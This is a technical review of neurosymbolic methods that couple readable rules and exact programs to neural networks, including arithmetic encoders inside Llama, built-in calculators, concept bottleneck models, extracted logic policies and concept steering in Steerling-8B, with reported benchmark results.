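(x ⊛ y)ᵢ = Σⱼ xⱼ yᵢ₋ⱼ

where positions count from 0 and wrap around at the end of the list. Binding (1, 2, 3) with (0, 1, 0), for example, moves every number one place to the right and gives (3, 1, 2). With less tidy vectors, binding mixes all the numbers together, and the result resembles neither input.

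Unbinding reverses this by binding the result with the inverse of y, written y†, which keeps the first number of y and reverses the order of the rest. For example, the inverse of (0, 1, 0) is (0, 0, 1). Binding (3, 1, 2) with it moves every number two places to the right, which restores (1, 2, 3). For most vectors the recovery is only approximate.

With a vector for each digit, place and label, the question "What is 920 mod 895?" (the remainder after dividing 920 by 895) becomes

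x = n₁ ⊛ (hundreds ⊛ 9 + tens ⊛ 2 + ones ⊛ 0) + n₂ ⊛ (hundreds ⊛ 8 + tens ⊛ 9 + ones ⊛ 5) + type ⊛ modulo

where n₁ and n₂ label the first and second number. To find the hundreds digit of the second number, a program unbinds n₂ and then "hundreds" from x, and takes the dot product of the result with the vector for each digit. The largest should belong to 8. The other six terms do not vanish, but unbinding turns them into noise that points in no particular direction. The vectors have 2,048 numbers each, according to Dhanraj (2025), in *Integrating Symbolic Reasoning into Large Language Models*, a thesis that describes the system in more detail and revises its results. Two random vectors of that size and of length 1 typically have a dot product of about 0.02, so six leftover terms add up to only about 0.05.

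### Choosing and running the program

An encoder, which is a single matrix, produces this vector from the hidden state of the question's last token just before layer 17 of Llama's 32 layers, where its errors were lowest. Dhanraj and Eliasmith suggest that in earlier layers the state does not yet contain enough information from the rest of the question, and that in later layers Llama's own intermediate results obscure the problem. The encoder is in effect a large probe. Dhanraj points out that because it is only a matrix, its success shows that the hidden state already holds the two numbers and the operation in fairly separate form.

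The encoder learned eight kinds of problem: remainders, products, greatest common divisors, least common multiples, remainders of squares, and three operations (AND, OR and XOR) on the binary digits of two numbers. The inputs have at most three digits, and the programs keep only the last three digits of longer answers. Llama represents any number of up to three digits as a single token, so it can produce the answer in one forward pass.

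To choose a program, the system unbinds "type" from the vector and compares the result with the vectors for the eight operations. If the highest similarity is above 0.8, it runs the program for that operation. Otherwise it leaves the network alone.

For 920 mod 895, the similarity to "modulo" is 1.03, and every other operation scores below 0.07. (The value can exceed 1 because the encoder's output only approximates the intended vector.) The rule fires, the system reads the six digits, and the program returns 25. Dhanraj and Eliasmith also tried a question about integer division, a type of problem absent from the encoder's training data. "Modulo" was again the closest match, but its similarity was only 0.57, so the rule did not fire and Llama answered without the program. With a threshold of 0.5, the rule would have fired and the system would have answered the division question with a remainder.

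The system meets all three conditions for a coupling. People can read and edit both the rule and the programs, although adding an operation presumably requires training the encoder to recognise it.

### Writing the answer back

The system encodes the answer in the same algebra, and a second matrix, the decoder, turns the resulting vector into a hidden state. The state that enters layer 17 is an equal mix of this and the original:

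h' = 0.5·h_decoder + 0.5·h

This mix halves the original state, which also weakens whatever Llama was computing on its own, whereas a steering vector is added to the original state without reducing it.

The decoder needed two rounds of training. In the first, it learned to reverse the encoder by rebuilding Llama's hidden states from their vectors. Those states all came from questions, so the decoder learned what a state looks like when it holds the numbers in a problem. The later layers normally compute with those numbers, and putting an answer in their place can disrupt that computation. In the second round, Dhanraj and Eliasmith ran the whole model with the decoder in place and adjusted only the decoder to raise the probability Llama gave the correct answer. The decoder therefore learns to write whatever makes the later layers produce the right token, which need not match how Llama itself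 would represent 25.

### How well it works

The table shows the percentage of correct answers reported in the first version of the paper, from January 2025. The last column gives the revised scores from the thesis. The system had no training on addition or integer division.

| Problem | Llama alone | Llama reasoning in writing | Llama with programs | With programs, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
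| Remainder (modulo) | 57.0 | 74.0 | 98.0 | 98.7 |
| Multiplication | 0.0 | 20.0 | 97.5 | 95.6 |
| Greatest common divisor | 62.8 | 94.0 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| Least common multiple | 2.0 | 9.0 | 88.2 | 87.3 |
| Square modulo | 3.0 | 22.0 | 65.3 | 58.9 |
| Binary AND | 2.0 | 3.0 | 92.3 | 91.2 |
| Binary XOR | 7.0 | 1.0 | 97.3 | 99.4 |
| Binary OR | 7.0 | 1.0 | 86.9 | 97.6 |
| Addition (untrained) | 100.0 | 77.0 | 99.7 | 98.2 |
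| Integer division (untrained) | 99.0 | 94.0 | 98.1 | 97.4 |

The gains are large on every task that Llama could not already do. The published version of the paper, *Improving Rule-based Reasoning in LLMs using Neurosymbolic Representations* (2025), reports 15.4 times more problems solved than with written reasoning or fine-tuning. That figure is an average of the ratios for each task, so it mostly reflects the tasks that the comparison models almost always failed. On XOR, for example, the thesis reports scores of 99.4% with programs and 1.1% with written reasoning, a ratio of 90. Across the eight trained tasks, its scores average 90% with programs and 31% with written reasoning, a ratio of about 3.

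The threshold mostly worked as intended on addition, where accuracy dropped only from 100% to 99.7%. The rule probably still fires on some addition questions, since the two scores would otherwise be identical, assuming both tests used the same questions. Fine-tuning an adapter on the same eight tasks, without such a switch, lowered addition accuracy much further, to 1.0% in the first version and 46.5% in the thesis. Dhanraj also tried questions from seven non-mathematical subjects, such as history and ethics, and none reached the threshold. Ordinary prose that contains numbers and words like "times" would be a harder test.

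The programs make no arithmetic mistakes, so every wrong answer must come from reading the problem or from writing the result. Dhanraj found that the encoder always ranked the right operation first on the trained tasks, which leaves misread digits as the only reading error. In the first version, the encoder misread 1.5% of hundreds digits, 2.0% of tens digits and 1.0% of ones digits. If these errors were independent, it would read all six digits correctly in

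(0.985 × 0.98 × 0.99)² = 91.3%

of problems. Yet the system got 97.5% of the products right, and Llama alone got none, so Llama was not rescuing many misread problems. The misreadings must cluster, either in a few problems or in particular tasks.

Square modulo has the opposite problem, with a score of 65.3%, far below 91.3%. Misreadings could explain the whole loss only if about half of all misreadings across the eight trained tasks occurred on this one, so the write-back may well cause part of it. Dhanraj suggests that a task with two steps, squaring and then taking a remainder, is harder to override from a single layer. But when he attached the same kind of system to the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B, it scored 83% on square modulo, so the difficulty depends on the model as well as the task. Over all ten tasks, the smaller model's average rose from 24.3% to 80.5%.

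The questions in these tests followed fixed patterns. Dhanraj and Eliasmith (2026) found in *Scalable Neurosymbolic LLM Reasoning via Multi-Token Encoding* that the original encoder averaged only 53.6% when the wording varied. A small transformer that reads the hidden states of many tokens, instead of only the last, raised the average to 93.1%.

### A calculator after the first layer

The integrated gated calculator (IGC) of Dietz and Klakow (2025), placed after layer 1 of Llama 3.1 8B, also reads many tokens. When the user's message ends, it uses attention over the whole message to extract an operator and the digits of two numbers. It takes the most probable value for each and calculates the result on the same GPU that runs the model. Learned gates set how much the result changes the hidden state of each token in the answer, so one calculation can supply an answer several tokens long.

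Ordinary training traces how small changes in each part affect the output. It cannot do this through the calculator, because a step that rounds everything to definite digits hides those effects. Dietz and Klakow therefore trained the part that reads the problem separately, on examples labelled with the right digits and operator. Meanwhile, they fed correct results to the part that writes the answer, so that it could start learning at once.

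The calculator was tested on BigBench Arithmetic, a benchmark with numbers of up to five digits. The comparison model was the same Llama with a trained adapter of equal size (17 million parameters) instead of the calculator.

| Operation | IGC | Adapter without a calculator |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 99% | 95% |
| Subtraction | 99% | 88% |
| Multiplication | 99% | 22% |
| Division | 98% | 75% |

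Both learned from the same data, so there is good evidence that the calculator causes the gap on multiplication. The design limits how long numbers can be, and raising that limit requires retraining. Dietz and Klakow saw no interference with tasks that need no arithmetic, but those tests used easily recognised templates.

IGC can read so early because it takes every token of the question as input. An encoder that takes only the last token must read from a later layer, after attention has gathered the numbers there. In Dhanraj's thesis, the multi-token encoder likewise misread the fewest digits at layers 1 and 2. But a hidden state at layer 1 is still close to the token it came from, so these systems mostly recover the text of the question, even though they nominally read internal signals. A few lines of code could extract the numbers from "What is 920 mod 895?" without any errors.

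*OccamLLM* (Dugan, Jiménez-Benetó and colleagues, 2024), an earlier system with the same aim, used a language model's hidden states to control a symbolic module that does exact arithmetic in a single step. Dugan and colleagues reported that the Llama version beat GPT-4o on average over several mathematical benchmarks, whether or not GPT-4o had a code interpreter.

### Rules compiled into weights

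The exact procedure can also be a neural network. Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Symbolic Operations*, translated written programs into attention weights so that small transformers can run them without training. One of these networks checks whether a list of 0s and 1s has an odd number of 1s. Attention gives every position access to the whole list. The network then counts the 1s and outputs 1 if the total is odd and 0 if it is even.

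The compiled networks join the language model at its output, and the highest-scoring token from either source becomes the next token. The language model's scores lie between 0 and 1, while a compiled network gives its chosen token a score of exactly 1, so that token is selected whenever the network's switch is on. In one illustration, the language model would have answered 364425 − 216582 with 148843, but the subtraction network supplied the correct answer, 147843. Weng and colleagues report near-perfect accuracy on numbers of up to 40 digits, with only 1–3% more computing time.

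The rule is explicit because it starts as a program that people can read. The compiled network gives its answer to the language model only as text and writes nothing into the model's hidden states, so the design is closer to a tool call that doesn't pause generation.

### A second model that operates the tools

Flamant, Ghai and Shimizu (2026), in *The Bicameral Model*, put a second language model between the network and the program. The primary model answers the user. An auxiliary model, which can use a calculator or another tool, runs beside it and produces one token for each of the primary's. Neither model sees the other's text. Instead, a trained network f translates the primary's hidden state h_p at one layer into a form that the auxiliary can use, and a learned gate σ between 0 and 1 sets how much of it enters the auxiliary's own state h_a:

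h_a' = (1 − σ)·h_a + σ·f(h_p)

A second, similar link runs from the auxiliary back to the primary. If a user asks for 4 × 3, the auxiliary writes `calc(4*3)` in its own text and receives 12 from the calculator. The second link carries this result into the primary's hidden state, and the primary writes the answer without receiving the calculator's syntax. Training changes only the two links, not the language models.

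For logic-grid puzzles, the auxiliary writes constraints such as `bob.color=red;`, and the solver Z3 finds the values that satisfy them all. The table gives accuracy for pairs of very small models. Each model has 0.5 billion parameters for arithmetic and word problems, and 0.6 billion for puzzles.

| Task | Primary model alone | With the auxiliary and its tool |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 36.2% | 96.5% |
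| Logic-grid puzzles (ZebraLogic) | 37.5% | 64.7% |
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 49.6% | about 40% |

The 96.5% comes from the best of 890 ways of choosing which layers to link, so it overstates the typical result. Still, 95.4% of those choices beat the primary model alone. In a control experiment, links of the same size, trained from scratch with the auxiliary bypassed, brought arithmetic accuracy to only 48.0%, so the tool accounts for most of the gain. Flamant and colleagues attribute the loss on school problems to interference, arguing that the base model already handled those problems fairly well and that the auxiliary's signals disturbed it more than the calculator helped.

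Most failures on the puzzles arose in writing the constraints rather than in solving them. Of 248 failures in one run, 65% involved constraints with names or values missing from the puzzle's definitions, and 24% ran out of space before the auxiliary had written all the constraints. The auxiliary also depended heavily on familiar wording. When its training data had no clues in ZebraLogic's style, the system scored 10.3% on that benchmark but solved 81.1% of puzzles like those it had trained on. Logic-LM had the same trouble translating problems for its solvers, and moving the exchange into hidden states has not removed it.

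### Sketchpad and the value of discrete steps

*Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) reverses the division of labour by having a small vision-language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, compute every digit while an ordinary program handles the bookkeeping. The program draws the problem on a grid and shows the model an image of three cells, such as two digits in a column and a carry. In one forward pass, the model outputs the resulting digit, the new carry and the next operation. The program writes these on the grid and shows the model the next three cells.

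Because the model receives nothing else, it has a limited number of possible inputs. For addition, each of two cells is blank or holds one of ten digits, and there may or may not be a carry, which gives 11 × 11 × 2 = 242 cases. All the operations together have 2,446 cases. Mohsenvand gave a computer-checked proof that the model is exact on numbers of any length if and only if it gets all these cases right, which it did when tested.

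Sketchpad correctly answered all 220 problems in a test of sums and products, with sums of up to 1,000 digits. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 217 correctly and Claude Opus 5.5 answered 216. Both made mistakes only on sums of at least 300 digits.

Sketchpad's program reads the model's outputs rather than its hidden states and returns results as images or text, so Sketchpad is not a coupling. In conversation, the model requests a calculation by writing a block of code, which makes this a text tool call where the tool is the same network. Comparing Sketchpad with couplings still shows what couplings lose. A hidden state depends on all the text before it, so nobody can list every state that an encoder might have to read. Mohsenvand also proved that no finite set of tests can guarantee exactness when each step can read the earlier ones. Putting an exact program behind an encoder therefore does not make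 the whole system exact.

The next table compares the designs by what they read, what computes and where the answer goes.

| Design | Reads | Computes with | Writes the answer to | Decides when to use it by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dhanraj and Eliasmith | Last token's hidden state, layer 17 | Python functions | The same hidden state | Written threshold |
| IGC | Hidden states of the whole question, layer 1 | Calculator on the graphics processor | Hidden states of the answer's tokens | Learned gates |
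| Neural networks compiled from rules | Tokens | Compiled attention weights | The next token | Compiled rule |
| Bicameral Model | Primary model's hidden states, at every token | Calculator, solver or Python, through a second model | Primary model's hidden states | Learned gates |
| Sketchpad | Model's text and outputs | The model, one digit at a time | A grid, then the text | Request in the model's text |

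Only the first design clearly meets all three conditions for a coupling. IGC and the Bicameral Model both read and write hidden states, and people can read the calculations they carry out. But learned gates determine whether a result has any effect, and those gates are not rules that a person can read or edit.

### Compared with an ordinary tool call

When the numbers are already in the prompt, a text tool call is simpler and easier to inspect. It works with any model that can write a request in the right format, even if the model's activations are inaccessible. It also sets no fixed limit on the length of the numbers or the kind of tool. Dietz and Klakow acknowledge both advantages and suggest that a model with IGC could still call an external tool for calculations that are too long for IGC.

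Logging the decoded inputs and the program's answer can recover some of the transparency lost in a coupling. For square modulo, a reader could use such a log to tell whether the encoder misread a digit or the program had the right answer and Llama gave another. But the log would not show what the later layers did with the program's answer. With a text call, the result at least stays in the context, where both the model and the reader can access it.

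The main argument for a coupling is speed. A tool call of ten tokens takes ten forward passes, while Dhanraj and Eliasmith's encoder and decoder add about 17 million parameters to one pass through a model with 8 billion. But neither they nor Dietz and Klakow report how long their methods take compared with a tool call. The saving also matters only if calculations are a large part of the work. The Bicameral Model can double the computation, because it runs two models throughout.

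Dugan and colleagues also argue that exact arithmetic inside the model is more secure than running code the model has written. This is a fair argument against a general code interpreter, which might execute something harmful, but a much weaker one against a calculator that accepts only arithmetic.

The existing comparisons of accuracy provide little evidence about which approach is better. Weng and colleagues compared their compiled networks with PAL, in which the language model writes Python code. On word problems that mix addition and subtraction, three models averaged 22.2% with compiled networks and 14.8% with PAL. But each model's score is a multiple of one eighteenth, which suggests that the test had only 18 problems. Flamant and colleagues gave one small model written instructions for using the puzzle solver. It scored 24.6% and never made a successful query. Unlike the Bicameral Model's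 links, that model had no training in the solver's language, and Flamant and colleagues expect that such training would probably close the gap.

Sketchpad shows that training can improve text calls even in a model with 0.8 billion parameters. After training, the model requested a calculation in 98.9% of the cases that needed one, compared with 80.9% with only four examples in its prompt. It wrote the correct calculation for 92.8% of word problems. But its accuracy on fresh GSM8K problems fell by 5.8 points, and the drop included problems where it made no call. Text calls can therefore have side effects too if a model needs retraining to make them.

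Dietz and Klakow argue for building a calculator into the network because a model that had one from the start of training would not have to learn to guess at sums and later unlearn the habit. It could also use exact results as steps in a longer internal computation. They leave this to future work. A built-in calculator would have its clearest advantage with intermediate values that the model never writes down, and so cannot pass to a tool through text. The Bicameral Model comes closest to testing this, because its auxiliary has to infer each calculation from hidden states alone, but the numbers in its arithmetic problems were still in the user's question.

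## Networks trained with rules as part of them

Rules attached to a trained network can use only the signals the network already has. In GAVEL's experiments, attention outputs carried its elements best, and Dhanraj and Eliasmith had to search Llama's layers for the one where the digits were easiest to read. The alternative is to build the rules, or the concepts they test, into the network during training. Training can then create a unit for each concept and make the output depend on that unit.

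This approach can't be used on models that someone else has already trained. It usually requires labels for every concept, and adding a concept later may mean training again. The rest of the network also adapts to the rules and may learn to bypass them.

Wagner and Garcez, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to AI Alignment*, start with a trained network and turn rules into constraints for further training. Each rule has a degree of truth between 0 and 1, and training adjusts the weights to raise the combined truth of the rules. One rule requires a credit model to predict default equally often, on average, for a protected and an unprotected group. These rules shape the weights, but nothing checks them after training, so they are not couplings. Nobody can remove one by deleting a line. Alsowail, Ho and Mackie, in *From MLPs to Logic*, replace a trained clinical classifier with a new network built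 only from rules extracted from it. Accuracy fell by 2 and 4 percentage points on two medical datasets.

### From RuleNet to neural production systems

*Rule Induction through Integrated Symbolic and Subsymbolic Processing* (McMillan, Mozer and Smolensky, 1991) presented RuleNet, a small network that learns rules for rewriting four-letter strings. Under one such rule, if slot 1 holds a letter from category W and slot 3 holds a letter from category Y, the network swaps the first two letters, writes "a" in slot 3 and copies slot 4. If "a" belongs to W and "c" to Y, the rule turns "abcd" into "baad". The training data contains only pairs of strings, so RuleNet has to learn the categories as well as the rules.

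It has one condition unit for each rule and computes its output as

y = Σ pᵢ Aᵢ x

where x is the input string, Aᵢ is the set of weights that carries out rule i's action, and pᵢ is a number between 0 and 1 that says how strongly rule i applies compared with the others. A written rule corresponds to a particular pattern of weights. For a condition that joins two categories with AND, two weights have the same value φ, the rest are zero, and the constant is −1.5φ, which is the arithmetic of a neuron that computes AND.

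Ordinary training seldom produces weights that express rules exactly. RuleNet therefore trains for 500 to 5,000 passes through the data, replaces its weights with the nearest ones that do, adds room for another rule and continues training. In one run, it had two rules covering 24.5% of the examples after 8,000 passes and five rules covering all of them after 20,000. On four test sets, RuleNet rewrote every new string correctly. Two comparison networks also learned the training strings perfectly, but rewrote only 7% to 35% of the new ones correctly. The test suited RuleNet because the strings came from rules of the form it can express. On a more natural task, working out the roles of nouns in simple sentences, its six rules handled 84% of 1,307 new sentences.

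KBANN, which Geoffrey Towell, Jude Shavlik and Michiel Noordewier introduced in 1990, starts from rules that people already have. To encode "if A AND B, then C", it gives the unit for C a weight of, say, 4 from both A and B and a threshold of 6, so that C switches on only when both are active (4 + 4 = 8). For OR, the threshold is 2, so either one is enough. KBANN then adds weak links from the other inputs, so that training can supply conditions the experts left out, and trains the whole network on examples. On 106 short DNA sequences, it made 4 errors in recognising which ones start the reading of a gene, while a standard network made 8. But once training changes the weights, the unit for C no longer computes exactly the written rule. RuleNet avoids this drift by repeatedly returning to exact rules.

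In *Neural Production Systems* (2021), Anirudh Goyal, Mozer and colleagues revived the idea of competing rules for larger networks. Their network divides its state into slots, roughly one per object. At each step, attention picks the rule and slot that match best, and the rule adds its output to that slot, leaving the other slots unchanged. When the task was to rotate or shift images of digits, the network learned a separate rule for each operation. But each rule is a small neural network with a learned vector for its condition, so people can see which rule fired but cannot read the rule itself.

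In models from Chris Eliasmith's group, people write the rules. Each rule's condition is a vector in an algebra like the one Dhanraj and Eliasmith later used for arithmetic. A simulation of the basal ganglia, a brain region involved in choosing actions, compares the current state with every condition and selects the rule with the closest match. That rule's action then writes new vectors into other parts of the model. Spaun, a 2012 model with 2.5 million simulated neurons, used such rules to switch between steps in eight tasks.

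### Predictions that pass through named concepts

Most later work fixes the concepts in advance. A concept bottleneck model, a design that Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, has two parts. In the notation of *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), they are

ĉ = g(x), and ŷ = f(ĉ)

The encoder g turns an input x, such as a photo, into scores ĉ for named concepts such as "red" and "round". The predictor f computes the answer, such as "apple", from those scores alone. Training compares both the concept scores and the answer with labels, so every training input needs a label for each concept.

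People can correct such a model while it runs. If poor light makes the encoder score "red" at 0.2, a person who can see that the fruit is red can set the score to 1, and f computes a new answer. Changing an ordinary probe's score would not affect the network's answer, because the network does not use that score.

The bottleneck also prevents f from distinguishing classes that differ only in something no concept covers. When f is an ordinary neural network, as it often is, people can see which concepts an answer depends on but not how f combines them.

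### A network that selects a rule

*Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* (Debot, Barbiero and colleagues, 2024) replaced the predictor f with a list of readable rules. The system, CMR, learns these rules during training. In each rule, every concept must be true, must be false, or is irrelevant. A neural network selects a rule based on the input, and a symbolic step evaluates that rule on the concept scores.

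In their example, a photo scores 0.8 for "red", 0.1 for "square" and 0 for "table". The selector gives a weight of 0.7 to the rule "apple if red AND NOT square", in which "table" is irrelevant. That rule holds with a probability of 0.8 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.72. Suppose that the remaining weight of 0.3 goes to a rule for green apples, "apple if NOT red AND NOT square", which holds with a probability of 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The answer "apple" then has a probability of

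0.7 × 0.72 + 0.3 × 0.18 = 0.558

The table compares CMR with a bottleneck whose predictor is a decision tree and with a network without concepts. The figures are percentages of correct answers, except for birds, where they are AUROC × 100.

| Task | Decision tree on concepts | CMR | No concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two handwritten digits | 96.7 | 97.3 | 83.3 |
| The same, without concepts for 0 and 1 | 77.6 | 94.7 | 83.3 |
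| Hair type and sex from celebrity photos | 49.6 | 63.2 | 65.3 |
| Bird species | 51.8 | 60.1 | 64.1 |
| Restaurant reviews | 83.2 | 85.1 | 88.7 |

In the digit tasks, CMR found all the correct rules. When its rulebook was too small for the sums, though, it merged several cases into one vague rule for the answer 8. People can also add rules during training. After Debot and colleagues added "3 and 5 make 8" by hand, the vague rule became "4 and 4 make 8".

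In the second row of the table, CMR's accuracy hardly falls even though, without concepts for 0 and 1, the concept scores cannot distinguish 0 + 2 from 1 + 2. The missing information must come through the selector, which sees the images. Debot and colleagues prove that the selector can determine the answer in any yes-or-no task with just three rules: "always yes", "yes if every concept is true" and "yes if every concept is false". To answer yes, it picks the rule that always holds, and to answer no, it picks one that fails on the current scores. The rules would then be readable but would not explain why the network gave its answer.

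To discourage this, training rewards the selector for choosing rules that resemble the concepts present in each positive example, with half credit for concepts that a rule does not use. This makes the rules more meaningful but does not remove the selector's freedom.

Some guarantees hold whichever rule the selector picks. For the celebrity photos, Debot and colleagues verified that CMR never answers "wavy hair" when the concept "bald" is true, because every usable rule for wavy hair requires "bald" to be false. People can check this before using the model, either by reading the rulebook or by running a program. The guarantee applies to the concepts the encoder predicts, so CMR may still label a bald man as having wavy hair if the encoder fails to recognise him as bald.

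### Editing a policy as a program

Baugh, Dickens and Russo (2025), in *Neural DNF-MT*, translate the whole decision-making part of a network into rules and back. Their networks learn policies, which determine what an agent does in each situation, by trial and error. "DNF" stands for disjunctive normal form, an OR of several ANDs, and the network has one layer for each operation. Inputs range from −1 (false) to 1 (true), and each unit computes

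ŷ = tanh(Σ wᵢxᵢ + β), with β = δ(max|wᵢ| − Σ|wᵢ|)

The unit behaves like AND when δ is 1 and like OR when δ is −1. With two weights of 6, the constant β is −6 for AND. Two true inputs then give 12 − 6 = 6, which counts as true, while one true and one false input give 0 − 6 = −6, which counts as false. In the output layer used for training, a version of softmax makes the action probabilities add up to 1.

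After training, a program removes connections that do not affect the agent's behaviour and rounds each remaining weight to −6, 0 or 6. It can then write out every unit as a rule. In a short corridor where the controls work backwards in one position, the resulting policy has two lines:

`action(left) :- in_s_1.`
`action(right) :- not in_s_1.`

The agent goes left in position 1 and right everywhere else. If it can see only the walls, positions 1 and 2 look the same, and no fixed choice works for both. The extracted program then chooses left with probability 0.581 and right with probability 0.419.

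These policies can be edited because their logic programs can be translated back into weights. In one environment, an agent had to open three doors and walk to a goal. Baugh and colleagues made two versions of this task in which the agent also had to operate the goal, standing in front of it in one and on top of it in the other. An ordinary network trained on the original task failed at both. For each version, Baugh and colleagues edited the logic program and converted it back into a network, which finished in the minimum number of steps without retraining.

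The edited rules use conditions such as a₁ and a₂, which an earlier layer of the network learned. To edit the rules sensibly, a person first has to look up what these conditions mean in terms of the squares the agent sees.

Rounding the weights can also change the policy. Of 32 networks trained on the door task, 26 learned to finish it, and 25 of those produced a working program. In the remaining network, an OR unit had three inputs at −0.51, 0.91 and −0.78, with weights of 1.29, 0.76 and 4.33. Its total, including the constant, was about −1.3, so the unit was false even though one of its inputs was true. After rounding, all three weights were 6 and the total became −6 + 6 − 6 + 12 = 6, so the unit became true and the program chose two actions at once. The trained unit had let a heavily weighted false input outweigh a true one, which an OR rule cannot express.

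Performance suffered more on less tidy tasks. In blackjack, extraction lowered the win rate from 42.2% to 40.8%, and the policy departed from a reference strategy in 28% of situations, up from 20%. In a taxi game, Baugh and colleagues could not get the logical network to learn by trial and error, so they had to train it to copy an ordinary network.

### A language model built around concepts

Those systems work with small sets of concepts. Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, trained Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, around tens of thousands of concepts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the model. It is a diffusion model, so it fills in masked tokens in blocks of 64 instead of writing strictly one token at a time.

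Between its last layer and its output, Steerling-8B replaces the hidden state with a sum of three parts:

h̄ = k̂ + û + ε, with k̂ = Σ kᵢKᵢ

Each named concept i has a score kᵢ between 0 and 1 and a learned direction Kᵢ. The second part, û, is a similar sum over unnamed concepts, and ε is the remainder. The score of each possible token is a weighted sum of the numbers in h̄, so it splits exactly into contributions from individual concepts. According to Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B*, there are about 33,000 named concepts and 100,000 that the model learned on its own.

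This design contains no written rules such as "if A AND B", so by itself it does not couple rules to a network. It does provide named signals that a rule could test and directions that a rule could write to.

No people could label a trillion tokens, so Guide Labs had language models derive the concepts from millions of documents and trained a smaller model to label the rest. A label applies to a passage of about 150 words or word pieces and does not say where in it the concept appears. Training combines the scores k_t of the passage's masked tokens into one:

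1 − Π(1 − k_t)

This formula is the same one that gives the chance of a false alarm over a conversation, used here deliberately. One confident token can account for the whole label, but so can many weak scores. For example, a hundred tokens at 0.01 each give 63%. A passage can therefore match its label even if the model hasn't learned which words express the concept.

The names themselves are fairly good. Nine people looked at lists of words typical of 100 concepts, and they judged the words to form a recognisable concept in 55% of their responses and to be incoherent in 17%. In a blind comparison, the machine-written names fitted the words better than names other people had written, averaging 3.98 out of 5 compared with 3.50.

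Guide Labs' release post, *Steerling-8B*, reports that over 84% of the contribution to each token comes from the concept module, and Madsen and colleagues later report 87.6%. Both figures combine named and unnamed concepts, so they do not show how much of a prediction people could trace to a label. Madsen and colleagues also tried training a smaller model without ε, the contribution from outside the concept module. This would have made the figure 100%, but the model lost so much capability that they kept ε.

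On seven benchmarks, Steerling-8B averages 51.6%, against 48.2% to 67.3% for six open models of similar size, each trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. These models differ in too many ways to show how much the concepts lower Steerling-8B's score. Smaller training runs with and without the concept module provide better evidence, and in those Madsen and colleagues found no performance penalty that grew with scale.

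### Steering Steerling-8B

To steer the model towards a concept, Guide Labs adds the concept's direction to the hidden states of masked tokens from a chosen layer onward. It adjusts the strength of each direction so that the largest effect on any token's score is the same for every concept. To suppress a concept, it lowers only the scores that the concept had been raising. Subtracting the direction for "academic and commercial publishing" had also made unrelated words such as "breakpoints" more likely, because the direction had been lowering their scores.

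*Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) includes an early evaluation of steering on 100 concepts, with 20 prompts each. A language model rated each text from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expressed the concept and, separately, for how well it was written. Steering raised the concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 and lowered the quality score from 1.633 to 1.371. Madsen and colleagues used the same scales on 72 concepts and also compared steering with prompting. The harmonic mean of the concept and quality scores is high only if both scores are high.

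| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Pretrained, concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Pretrained, steered | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| After further training, steered | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering expressed the concept more strongly than prompting did, but it reduced quality enough that prompting scored better overall. After the further training, steering matched the prompted pretrained model. There is no prompting score for the further-trained model, which may well respond better to prompts too.

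The model computes with its concept directions after the last layer, in the concept module, and Guide Labs argues that this makes them suitable for steering. But steering also adds them in earlier layers. In the pretrained model, about a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly Guide Labs steered towards them. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the absence of such additions during training. They added short training phases in which a program injected a concept's direction and rewarded the model for activating the concept and choosing words typical of it. In two otherwise identical runs, these phases raised the harmonic mean from 1.09 to 1.19 and left the benchmark scores almost unchanged. Building concepts into the network therefore did not make it respond reliably to write-back, which required separate training.

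An outside test was less favourable. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, asked Steerling-8B to spot urgent cases among patient descriptions. They then set the 20 concepts most closely tied to each type of hazard to various levels. The best setting was zero, which corrected 17 of 85 missed emergencies but spoiled 25 of 47 correct detections. Switching the hazard concepts off therefore caught more hazards than switching them on. Setting random concepts to zero corrected 26 and spoiled 29, so the choice of concepts made no detectable difference. This suggests that the changes mostly disrupted the output indiscriminately.

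Steerling-8B was a poor candidate for this task because it was a base model not trained to follow instructions, and it detected only 35% of the hazards to begin with. The result is evidence against using the model's concepts to repair a decision it makes badly, but is less informative about using them to steer the topic of a text.

### When every rule holds and the concepts are wrong

A network trained together with rules can learn a reasoning shortcut, which *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) defines as an unwanted assignment of concepts that still leads to correct answers. This can happen because the network is often trained only on whether its final answer is correct, so it can link the symbols in the rules to concepts other than the ones they name.

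Suppose a network reads handwritten digits and a fixed rule adds them. The training data give only the sums: 1 + 2 = 3, 0 + 3 = 3, 0 + 0 = 0 and 3 + 3 = 6. A network that reads every 1 as 2 and every 2 as 1 gets all four sums right, because 2 + 1 is also 3, but given two 1s it answers 4 instead of 2.

Suppose a network is trained with the rule that a car must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. If the network confuses the two, the car still stops every time, so nobody notices the mistake until someone reuses the concepts in a rule that lets ambulances go through red lights but requires them to stop for pedestrians.

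A network can also satisfy a rule by keeping the rule's condition false. The rule "if there is a pedestrian, brake" holds whenever the network predicts no pedestrians. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes this as a separate kind of shortcut, and as a particular problem when the rules provide most of the training signal, as they do when labelled examples are scarce.

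One remedy is to label some concepts directly. In the digit example, a few images labeled "1" would end the swap. Another is to add tasks that a network with swapped concepts would get wrong, such as the sum 1 + 0 = 1, for which the swapped network outputs 2. Researchers have also required networks to reconstruct the input from their concepts. This prevents a network from merging 1 and 2 into one concept, but not from swapping them, because the part that redraws the image can learn the swapped concepts just as easily. Others train several networks and treat disagreement between them as a warning. In the digit example, some networks would probably read a 1 as 1 and others as 2, which shows that the data fit both readings.

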